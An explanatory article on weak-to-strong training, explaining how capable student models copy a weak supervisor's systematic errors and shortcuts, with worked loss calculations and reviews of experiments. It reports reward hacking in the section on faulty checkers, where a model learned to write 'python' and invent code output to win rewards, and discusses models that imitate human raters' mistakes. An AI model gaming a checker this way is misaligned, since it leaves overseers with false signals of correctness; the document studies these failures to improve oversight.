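# When strong students learn the shortcuts behind a weak supervisor's labels

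## What does it mean to learn a supervisor's shortcut?

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model, the strong student, with labels from a less capable source, the weak supervisor. The supervisor may be a keyword rule, a hurried annotator or a small model, and some of its labels are wrong. The student has already learned a great deal about language or images in pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data. Developers fine-tune the student on the weak labels, in a shorter round of training on a single task, and then score both supervisor and student against correct labels.

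Interest in the method comes from a worry about oversight. Developers shape AI systems partly through human ratings of their outputs, and rating gets harder as the systems take on work that people cannot easily check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying the problem by analogy, with a small model as the rater and a much larger one as the student. They hoped the student would already have the needed ability from pretraining, so that it could learn which task to do even from flawed labels. A student that merely copied its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would be of little use.

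A weak supervisor's mistakes are most dangerous when they follow a pattern. The supervisor often judges by a cue, a surface feature such as a keyword, the length of an answer or the background of a photograph. The cue only partly predicts the target concept, which the labels are meant to express. Deciding by the cue instead of the concept is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder test conditions. A supervisor's shortcut is harder to detect than most, because a student that copies it will score perfectly on any benchmark labeled by the same supervisor.

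### Three models and two scores

Burns and colleagues compare three models. For their language tasks they fine-tune a small model on true labels for half of a dataset and use it to label the other half. They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling: the performance the student could reach if nothing were wrong with its labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

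PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. If agreement is 100%, the two have the same accuracy, so the PGR must be 0. But a PGR of 0 does not imply full agreement, because a student can match its supervisor's accuracy while making quite different mistakes.

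### Why the keyword fits better

Suppose a rule labels 1,000 film reviews, half of them favourable. It marks a review positive if the word "brilliant" appears and negative otherwise, and it labels 800 correctly. The cue is the word, and the target concept is whether the reviewer liked the film. The 200 reviews that the rule mislabels are conflict examples, inputs on which the cue and the concept give different labels. One might complain that a brilliant cast was wasted on a dull script, and another might praise a film without using the word.

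Suppose one student has learned to read sentiment perfectly, so its answers match 80% of the labels, while another has learned to look for the word and matches 100%. Training usually minimises log loss, which for each review is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the label, measured in nats. The loss is close to zero when a confident answer matches the label and large when it contradicts the label.

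The sentiment student has the lowest average loss when its confidence is 0.8, the fraction of labels that match its predictions. Its loss is then −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, on each of the 800 matching reviews and −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, on each conflict example. The average is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, about 0.50 nats per review. At a confidence of 0.99, the average rises to 0.93. The keyword student's predictions match every label, so its loss shrinks towards zero as its confidence grows. At 0.99, its loss is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, on every review.

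So the training loss favours the cue by a factor of about fifty. More reviews from the same rule would not help, since each new batch would contain the same proportion of conflict examples, mislabelled in the same way. Burns and colleagues argue more generally that, with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Holding back some of the rule's labels for validation would not help either, because the keyword student would score higher on those too, 100% to 80%.

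Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had reached a similar conclusion by argument. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond, and people who watch the camera footage and answer questions about it. A model trained on those answers might become a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out about the room, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the people ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. If they make none, the two fit equally well, so the loss doesn't determine which one the model becomes. Christiano and colleagues allow that a training method with some independent leaning towards the honest answer could tolerate a small amount of error, but they have in mind error rates well below one in ten thousand. The film rule errs on one review in five.

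On this reasoning, a student should rarely beat a supervisor with a consistent shortcut. Yet in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, the student beat its supervisor, and they concede that it is "not obvious why this should happen at all". Their supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes are less regular than a keyword rule's, so the result does not contradict the film calculation. But it does show that fit to the labels does not fully explain what a student learns. The calculation compares two finished students without determining which one training will produce. Real training starts from a pretrained model and stops after a limited number of steps on limited data. Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the weak label.

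A large model could also lower its loss by reading sentiment and memorising the 200 exceptions one by one. It would then fit the training labels and still classify new reviews correctly, so low training loss is not proof that the student has learned the keyword.

### What changes when the labels are true

Machine-learning researchers have long studied spurious correlations, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but stop predicting it elsewhere. Most of that work assumes true labels. If the same 1,000 reviews are given true labels, the two losses swap, to 0.01 nats for the sentiment student and 0.50 for the keyword student. The 200 conflict examples then push the model towards the concept, whereas under the rule's labels they push it towards the cue.

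A model can fit training examples that conflict with a shortcut and still partly rely on that shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image model fitted every training image, including those 56, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

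The order of learning also differs. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained image models on true labels with a strong cue present, such as handwritten digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. They call an example bias-conflicting if a rule based on the cue would get it wrong, which is the same idea as a conflict example here. The loss on those examples rose at first, while the model learned the colour. It began to fall only once the loss on the ordinary examples was close to zero and the conflict examples were the main thing left to fit. A student trained on keyword labels has no such second phase once it has learned to rely on the word. Its loss is low on all examples, so no high-loss group remains to correct it or alert the trainer.

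Nam and colleagues also found that a cue does not always do harm. When 99% of the training digits had their usual colour, a model trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they reversed the task and asked for the colour, the correlation with the digit barely lowered accuracy. They interpret this to mean that a model relies on a cue only if the cue is easier to learn than the target. Their labels were true, so the concept fit them best, and the finding may not hold for labels that the cue fits best. But it does suggest that a model can favour what is easier to learn over what fits the labels better, as a student would have to do to avoid relying on the keyword.

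### Two ways for a cue to enter the labels

The film rule computes its labels directly from the cue word, so a student that detects the word can predict every label. The rule mislabels 200 reviews, and these are exactly the conflict examples.

The supervisor could instead be a small model that relies on the word but not exclusively. Suppose its own training reviews had true labels but a skewed selection, in which nearly every review containing "brilliant" was favourable. It would give the word too much weight but still learn something about sentiment. Suppose it then labels 1,000 new reviews, including 300 conflict examples, and follows the word on 200 of those and the sentiment on 100. If it labels the other 700 correctly, its accuracy is 80%, the same as the rule's. But a student that follows only the word now matches 900 labels instead of all 1,000, and its lowest possible loss is about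 0.33 nats, compared with an unchanged 0.50 for the sentiment student. The cue's advantage is now much smaller, and a third of the conflict examples have correct labels that favour sentiment. A student that reproduced the small model's own mixture of word and sentiment would have the lowest loss.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) examine this case in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They point out that the skew can enter through both the labelled data used to train the supervisor and the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. Standard methods against spurious correlation do not address labels biased by another model.

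### Telling the outcomes apart

A student trained on the film rule's labels may learn the keyword, the sentiment, or a mixture of the two. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which it has learned. The table shows five imaginary students, each tested on 1,000 new reviews with the same proportions as before. The ceiling is 100%, and "slips" are mistakes unrelated to the keyword.

| What the student does | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy on conflict examples | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the rule | PGR |
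|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the keyword | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Follows sentiment, slips on one review in five | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% | 0 |
| Follows the keyword on half the conflict examples | 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Follows sentiment, slips on one review in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% | 0.5 |
| Follows sentiment without slips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 1 |

The two students at 80% have the same accuracy and the same PGR but have learned different things, and the same is true of the two at 90%. Accuracy on the conflict examples distinguishes the students in each pair. The difference would matter if the mix of reviews changed. On a site where reviewers used "brilliant" mostly in sarcasm, the keyword student would be wrong most of the time, while the student that makes mistakes on one review in five would be about as accurate as before.

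Agreement with the supervisor is also useful evidence. A student that got every conflict example right could agree with the rule on at most 80% of reviews, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the student shares some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found that, with ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, even though the students outperformed their supervisors. They conclude that the students were imitating some of the errors, which would make them mixtures. Some of the shared errors may have another cause, since some questions are hard for both models and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The training curves are better evidence of copying, because when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training on the weak labels continued.

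Waterbirds shows how misleading an average can be. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, average test accuracy was 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%. Conflict examples were so rare that near-total failure on them barely lowered the average.

PGR has the same weakness because it is calculated from overall accuracies, but research on the problem still usually aims to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached only 0.23 by tuning earlier methods. One of the agents' better methods gave no clear gain on a production model. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct.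 A student that used this pattern could get a high PGR by replacing its supervisor's shortcut with a new one, and a test on conflict examples for the old cue would not detect the new shortcut. Such a test works only for a cue that someone has thought of, and it needs true labels for inputs that the supervisor gets wrong.

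## Does the pattern of errors matter if the error rate is fixed?

The film rule mislabels 200 reviews in 1,000. An annotator who understood every review but pressed the wrong key one time in five would mislabel about as many, but only the rule's mistakes can be predicted from the text. A student trained on the annotator's labels would match 68% of them by looking for "brilliant" and 80% by reading sentiment. No student could get a lower average loss on new reviews than the sentiment student's 0.50 nats, because nothing in a review predicts the annotator's slips.

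In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues report three experiments in which they held the supervisor's accuracy constant and varied how easily the student could predict its errors.

### Errors that the student can reproduce exactly

The first experiment used SciQ, a collection of science exam questions that the researchers turned into a yes-or-no task. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, which gave them a long list of numerical features for each question. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the features. A supervisor's probe could use only the first k features, while the student's could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the features that the supervisor lacked. The supervisors learned from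 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 for the student.

The students barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied errors too. They still agreed less than 100% of the time, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

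They then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The students became substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from. In a third version, the researchers added varying amounts of random noise to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor had been before the noise.

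The third version shows another way PGR can be misleading. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is right 80% of the time and random noise then flips 15% of its labels, leaving them 71% accurate (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15). A student that recovers the supervisor's original answers scores 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR against the noisy labels is 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47, even though it has corrected none of the supervisor's systematic mistakes. A real supervisor's errors may also be a mix of random and systematic ones, so a positive PGR does not prove that the student corrected any error it could have predicted.

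A simplified student helps explain these results. Suppose it has plenty of data and no built-in biases, and it gives each input the most common label among the inputs it cannot distinguish from that one. Each row of the table describes a supervisor that is 80% accurate.

| Share of inputs where the errors fall | Wrong labels among those inputs | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 100% |
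| One half | 40% | 100% |
| One third | 60% | 67% |
| One fifth | 100% | 80% |

The student corrects errors wherever the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. If the error rate is below one half, random flips are in the minority everywhere. Errors that the student can pinpoint are in the majority wherever they occur, so the student copies them all. In the third row, it does worse than its supervisor because it always answers wrongly where 60% of the labels are wrong. A pretrained student does have preferences, and a strong preference for the concept could outweigh a narrow majority of wrong labels.

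The SciQ probes were close to this simplified student, since a probe starts with little bias towards the truth over the supervisor's version of it. Fine-tuning changes much more of a model than training a probe does, but Burns and colleagues found that probes and fine-tuned models gave qualitatively similar weak-to-strong results on their other language tasks.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a more general result for linear students trained to minimise squared error. A student's error depends on the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the supervisor's total error does not determine the size of that part. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student does better than its supervisors, with an error of 3, if it cannot represent the largest component of their error, and worse, with an error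 of 6, if it can.

### Six supervisors with the same accuracy

In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues went back to whole language models and tried six sets of weak labels on each dataset. One set came from a small model, as in their main experiments. They made the other five by flipping enough of the true labels to match the small model's accuracy.

| Which labels are wrong | A situation with similar errors |
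|---|---|
| Those the small model gets wrong | A less capable supervisor |
| A random selection | Slips of the hand or lapses of attention |
| Those on the longest prompts, counted in characters | A rater who gives up on long texts |
| Those on the shortest prompts | A rater who needs more context than short texts provide |
| Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | Questions that are hard for the student too |
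| Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently correct | A supervisor who is wrong about exactly what the student knows best |

The situations in the right-hand column are only illustrations. Burns and colleagues say they aim to cover pure noise, biases that are easy or hard to model, and adversarial bias.

On a given dataset, the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are the same for all six sets, so any difference in PGR comes from the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues report that generalisation varied "wildly" between the sets. Students generalised well from some patterns, including random flips. The researchers call such patterns trivial to find and warn that random noise is a poor model of human error. The benefit of methods such as the confidence loss also depended on the pattern. Someone who tested a training method only on randomly corrupted labels could therefore greatly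 overestimate how well it works.

The error patterns also affected the course of training. The researchers tracked agreement between student and supervisor on three datasets. With the small model's labels, the student often improved and then declined, as in the main experiments. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout, because it learned the signal in the labels but not the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, it started to fit the errors much sooner than with the small model's labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a theoretical study, finds a similar early rise and later decline in a simple neural network trained on a weaker network's labels. When data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can undo the gain.

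Burns and colleagues say length errors are easy to fit but don't explain why. A likely reason is that a single threshold separates the wrong labels from the right ones. A language model processes text in order and keeps track of position, so it already has information about length. Every example beyond the threshold has a wrong label, so they all push the student in the same direction. A small model's mistakes, by contrast, depend on many details of wording and subject matter, so a student would need far more examples to find the pattern in them.

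Length plays a different role here from the keyword in the film rule. Suppose half of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, length is unrelated to the answer, and a supervisor mislabels the longest 200. A student that judges by length alone matches only 500 of the supervisor's labels, because length doesn't help it choose between yes and no. A student that answers every question correctly matches 800. To match all 1,000, a student has to work out the right answer and reverse it whenever the question is long. By the definition used so far, length is not a cue, because it predicts the supervisor's errors but not the target concept.

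If the supervisor instead labelled every long answer correct and every short one incorrect, the student could match all the labels without understanding any of the questions. It would need only one step, checking the length, so we might expect it to learn this rule at least as fast as the reversal. Burns and colleagues did not include such a supervisor, but their result does show that a student can quickly learn where a supervisor goes wrong, even when it also needs to know the right answer to predict the label.

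The two kinds of supervisor would also harm their students in different ways. A student that had fully learned the reversal would be right on every short question and wrong on every long one, so someone who noticed the pattern could correct it by reversing its answers to the long questions. No similar correction would recover the right answers from a student that had learned only to judge by length.

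### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues left the weak labels unchanged but added a sentence to the end of every prompt stating whether the small model had labeled the answer correct or incorrect, followed by "What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating the one in the prompt.

Plain training then recovered almost none of the performance gap, with an average PGR of 0.002 (± 0.003), compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the opinion in the prompt, the confidence loss reached a PGR of only 0.046 (± 0.108), down from about 0.8 on the original tasks. The margin is wide because results varied between tasks. The confidence loss still gave a worthwhile gain on several, but students generalised poorly on most.

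This is the best controlled of the three comparisons, because the supervisor made the same mistakes on the same questions with and without the added sentence. Only the ease of predicting its answers changed, and this removed nearly all of the student's advantage. It is also the most artificial comparison, because real supervisors rarely attach their verdict to each question and few cues reveal every label. Most supervisors presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and the opposite one, random flips.

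The error rate still matters. In the main experiments, the students' PGR on language tasks rose with the size of the supervisor as well as the size of the student. The error rate limits how many mistakes the student can learn, and the predictability of those mistakes affects how many it does learn. Predictability also depends on the student. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor will generalise less well from its labels. Their students had no special training in imitating small models, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be much better at anticipating human mistakes. If so, these experiments would understate the problem.

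### Errors made by real models

Burns and colleagues tested models from 2023 on classification tasks, and they invented most of the error patterns. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated their basic experiment with open models. A supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters labelled data for a student with 8 billion, and the student outperformed it on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. But all the labels came from the supervisor or from models trained on its labels, so the replication did not compare error patterns.

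*Great Models Think Alike* approached the question by comparing pairs of real models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. The paper measured how similar each supervisor and student were before the student's training, to see whether similarity predicted the student's later gain. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, and not only on the supervisor's accuracy.

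In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared a real model's mistakes with random mistakes at the same rate. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and their students were small image networks. Each student learned from thousands of weak labels and a smaller number of expert labels. The researchers scored each student by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

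BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of lymph-node tissue images in a cancer-detection task. Students trained on 50,000 of its labels reached an AUC of 0.841 to 0.854, hardly better than BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. Students trained on 50,000 correct labels randomly flipped at the same rate reached 0.938 to 0.958. By a formula Xu and colleagues use, a yes-or-no label with a 27.2% chance of a random flip carries about 16% of the information in a correct one, so 50,000 of them would be worth nearly 8,000 correct labels. In practice, the students trained on flipped labels scored about as well as students trained on only 1,000 to 5,000 expert labels. Random errors made the labels less informative, but BiomedCLIP's errors also limited how much students could learn from them.

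The gap reached 0.195 on photographs of skin lesions, which students had to sort into eight diagnoses. But Xu and colleagues had BiomedCLIP label each lesion only as malignant or benign, so its labels left out most of the detail the students needed. Some of the gap must come from that missing detail.

On chest X-rays, by contrast, BiomedCLIP's errors did less harm than random ones, by 0.027 to 0.044. The students had to detect 15 labels at once, most of them rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain disease. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 36 of the true cases marked positive and adds about 269 false positives, so only 12% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but abnormal X-rays are more likely to show almost any of the diseases. With 100 expert labels, students detected fluid in the lungs with an AUC of 0.799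 using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 using randomly flipped ones. Random errors are therefore not always less harmful, because a student needs enough data to average them out, and may need a great deal for rare classes.

These students had far fewer parameters than their supervisor, so the study does not directly test weak-to-strong training. But it does show that the contrast between random and systematic errors also appears with real mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites similar evidence from NoiseBench, a test of models that pick out names in text. The models found real errors by experts, crowd workers and language models considerably harder to handle than simulated noise.

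With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong label an input receives. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) describes tests with mislabelled examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, drawing the wrong ones evenly from all the other classes lowered the score by 3.9 points, and drawing them from the three classes most like the true one lowered it by 7.0. Drawing every wrong label from one rival class lowered the score by 13.2 points more than spreading them out. Wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones more easily when they are concentrated in one class. The examples appear to have been part of the model's prompt, so the figures may not apply to training.

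### When the student can produce the errors itself

In classification, the inputs are fixed and the supervisor's error rate stays the same during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker rewards the ones it accepts. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to write more answers of that kind, which raises the checker's error rate.

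In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested different patterns of checker errors on sums of several decimal numbers, where every answer could be checked exactly. They trained models, including Qwen3-1.7B, with deliberately faulty checkers. With a perfect checker, Qwen answered 85.6% of test questions correctly on a single try. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the score fell only to 82.2%. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the score fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to otherwise sensible reasoning and scored 64.3%.

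The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. The reliability of the errors also mattered, since the model no longer exploited "python" when it earned a reward for a wrong answer only half the time.

Length errors did less damage here, although the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned them quickly. Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers whose length was within a certain range. In most cases this only slowed learning, and the share of wrong answers accepted stayed below 30%. The harm was greater when the range was close to the model's usual answer length. Recognising that a text is long is apparently easier than writing one of a particular length, so a pattern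 that is easy to learn in one kind of training can be hard to exploit in another.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They also report that models tolerate random errors only up to a point. One model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips, but another collapsed when only 30% were flipped. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, randomly rejecting half of all correct answers lowered OLMo3-7B's score from 93.5% to 80.0%.

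The same fault can also affect two models differently. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, so it never received the false reward, and it learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

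## What do students learn from keyword-labelled text?

The film rule is a simplified version of a common way to label text cheaply. Someone who knows the subject writes a few rules, runs them over a large collection of documents and trains a classifier on the resulting labels. These datasets are useful for studying shortcuts because anyone can find the cue by reading the rule, and researchers sometimes have true labels for the same documents.

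### How labelling rules work

A labelling rule is usually a few lines of code that either assign a document a class or abstain. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for Amazon product reviews. One rule marks a review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars", which works for "five stars" but fails for "one star". Another marks a review as negative if it contains "poorly", "useless", "horrible" or "money", so it mislabels a review in which a customer says they had never spent money better than on a new pool.

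Words such as "star" and "money" are seed words because their presence makes a rule assign a class. Some rules use longer word lists, such as the names of countries. The film rule labels every review, but most real rules abstain when they find no match, and the share of texts they cover varies greatly. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists figures for several sets of hand-written rules. Five rules for film reviews each cover 24% of the reviews and are 70% accurate, on average. A set of 73 rules for spam text messages has an average accuracy of 97%, but each rule covers less than 1% of the messages.

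When several rules apply to the same document and disagree, a label model combines their votes, either by simple majority or by estimating each rule's accuracy and weighting its votes to match. Because the label model has no true labels, it can follow the wrong rule. In the Amazon example, a "one star" review that also contained "poorly" received one positive and one negative vote, and Snorkel, a widely used label model, marked it positive. The student trains on the combined labels. Developers train a student instead of using the rules alone because it can also classify documents that no rule covers.

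Language models can now write the rules too, but the keyword cue remains. When Huang and colleagues asked Codex, an early code-writing model, for a rule to detect spam comments on YouTube, it produced one that marks a comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and as genuine otherwise. On average, rules from this kind of prompt covered 59% of comments with 65% accuracy, while hand-written rules covered 17% with 83% accuracy.

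### Word lists and random flips

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested how well a pretrained student, the 110-million-parameter language model BERT, learns from such labels. On AG-News, a collection of English news articles on four topics, they switched a chosen share of the true labels to other topics at random. They also used news headlines in two African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá, with labels from word lists. For the class "Africa", for example, a rule searched for the names of African countries and their capitals.

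| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy after training on true labels | Accuracy after training on weak labels, stopped early | Accuracy after training on weak labels to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, random flips | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News, random flips | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Yorùbá, word lists | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa, word lists | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

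With early stopping, BERT lost about 9 points on AG-News when 70% of the labels were randomly wrong, but nearly 37 points on Hausa when 50% were wrong because of word-list errors. The smaller loss on AG-News is less surprising given that the random errors were spread evenly over three wrong topics. Each wrong topic received about 23% of the labels, so the right one, with 30%, was still the most common.

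The last two columns show that stopping training early helped much more with random flips than with word-list labels. Zhu and colleagues held back some of the weakly labelled examples and kept the version of BERT that matched their labels best. At 70% random flips, this raised the score by 42 points, because BERT learned the topics before it memorised the wrong labels. On the word-list labels, it raised the score by less than one point. Using true labels to choose the stopping point changed the result by only one or two points. So there was hardly any stage of training at which BERT had learned the topics but not the rules' mistakes.

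The losses on individual examples support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues recorded BERT's loss on every training label when they stopped training, to test whether high losses could identify the wrong labels. With 70% random flips, the AUC was above 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With word-list labels, it was much lower. Zhu and colleagues conclude that BERT fitted the right and wrong labels at similar rates, perhaps because the wrong ones also depended on the text. For example, a headline about a Nigerian striker joining an English club contains the same country name as a headline about Nigeria, so a student that has learned the name will fit both labels easily.

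This undermines remedies that treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks, each choosing low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on Hausa from 47.0% to 31.7%. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, got 48.1% from co-teaching on the same data, so the damage may depend on the details of the method. But they gained little from removing high-loss examples before training. Accuracy was 47.2% on Hausa and fell from 64.7% to 62.2% on Yorùbá. Their best method trained two classifiers and relied on the examples where the classifiers agreed. It recovered about 2 of the 36 points lost on Hausa and 3 of the 11.5 lost on Yorùbá.

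The comparison between AG-News and Hausa has several confounds, however. BERT trained on 108,000 English articles averaging 44 words but only 2,045 Hausa headlines averaging 10 words, and the African languages required a multilingual version of the model. Random flips might also have done serious damage on Hausa, because there was so little data to average out the errors.

The errors were also distributed differently across classes. In the Hausa data, wrong labels outnumbered right ones for the class "nigeria", and the rules often assigned politics stories to that class. If most of a class's labels are wrong in the same way, a student can learn the wrong answer without detecting any keyword. Yorùbá is a fairer comparison because the right label remained the most common one in every class. Yorùbá lost 9.7 points with 33% wrong labels, compared with 2.0 for AG-News with 40%. But Yorùbá had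 only 1,340 training headlines, even fewer than Hausa. A test with random flips on the same Hausa and Yorùbá headlines would have removed most of these doubts, but Zhu and colleagues did not report one.

### The same documents with the errors shuffled

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, ran this kind of control on English text. They gave each document the label of the class whose seed words appeared in it most often. They then made a second set of labels for the same documents by randomly flipping true ones. The flips mistook each class for each other class as often as the seed words did, so the error rates also matched, both overall and within each class. If the seed words put 5% of sports posts under computing, the flips also put 5% there, but those posts were picked at random.

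For each set, Dong and colleagues trained BERT, ranked the labels by BERT's confidence in them, and counted the errors among the labels it was most confident about. BERT's confidence was a good guide to which labels were right after training on random flips, but a much poorer one after training on seed-word labels. Language, dataset size and the mix of classes cannot explain this difference, since they were the same across the sets. The experiment did not measure BERT's accuracy on new documents, so it supports the loss analysis by Zhu and colleagues more directly than it explains the large fall in accuracy on Hausa.

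Two examples from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, show how the errors arise. Keyword matching labelled a post about pointless options on cars "Computer" because it mentioned power windows, and a post about arrests at an abortion protest "Science" because it mentioned a circuit judge. Nearly every training document that mentions "windows" has the label "Computer", so BERT learns to predict that label confidently whenever the word appears, even if the rest of the post is about cruise control and power seats. Its confidence then mostly reflects whether a document contains a seed word, and every labelled document does.

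BERT must also have learned many other words that go with each topic. On AG-News, the seed words label 27% of the documents, with about 84% accuracy. A student that knew only the seeds and guessed among the four topics everywhere else would score about 41% (0.27 × 0.84 + 0.73 × 0.25) on documents with the same share of seeds. Dong and colleagues report 83.9% for BERT trained on all the seed-word labels, with extra rounds in which it added its own most confident predictions as labels. The student probably judges by topic when there is no seed word and gives the seed too much weight when there is one.

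### What deleting the seed word changes

If the seed word causes the problem, the simplest response is to remove it. Dong and colleagues deleted the assigned class's seed words from each document, kept the label, and trained BERT on the remaining text. They then trained the final classifier on the half of the weak labels in which this model was most confident.

With "windows" deleted, the post about car options is labelled "Computer" but contains only words about cars. Most other documents with that label discuss things like serial ports, so BERT's confidence in the label should be lower for this post. That makes the error easier to detect, much like a randomly flipped label.

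Likewise, if someone deleted "brilliant" from all 1,000 reviews, and no other wording revealed where it had been, the film rule's 200 errors would remain but would be as hard to predict as the annotator's slips.

The table gives accuracy on six tasks. "Chosen by confidence" means that BERT selected half of the labels without any deletion, and "only correct labels" is an ideal case where the researchers used true labels to discard every error. The NYT tasks use *New York Times* articles, and the Rotten Tomatoes task uses short film reviews.

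| Task | Wrong seed-word labels | All labels | Chosen by confidence | Chosen after seed deletion | Chosen after random deletion | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 4 topics | 16.3% | 83.9% | 82.2% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 12.5% | 80.5% | 78.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 25.7% | 68.2% | 64.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 81.1% |
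| NYT, 5 topics | 11.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| NYT, 26 topics | 31.8% | 73.0% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 96.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 2 sentiments | 28.4% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

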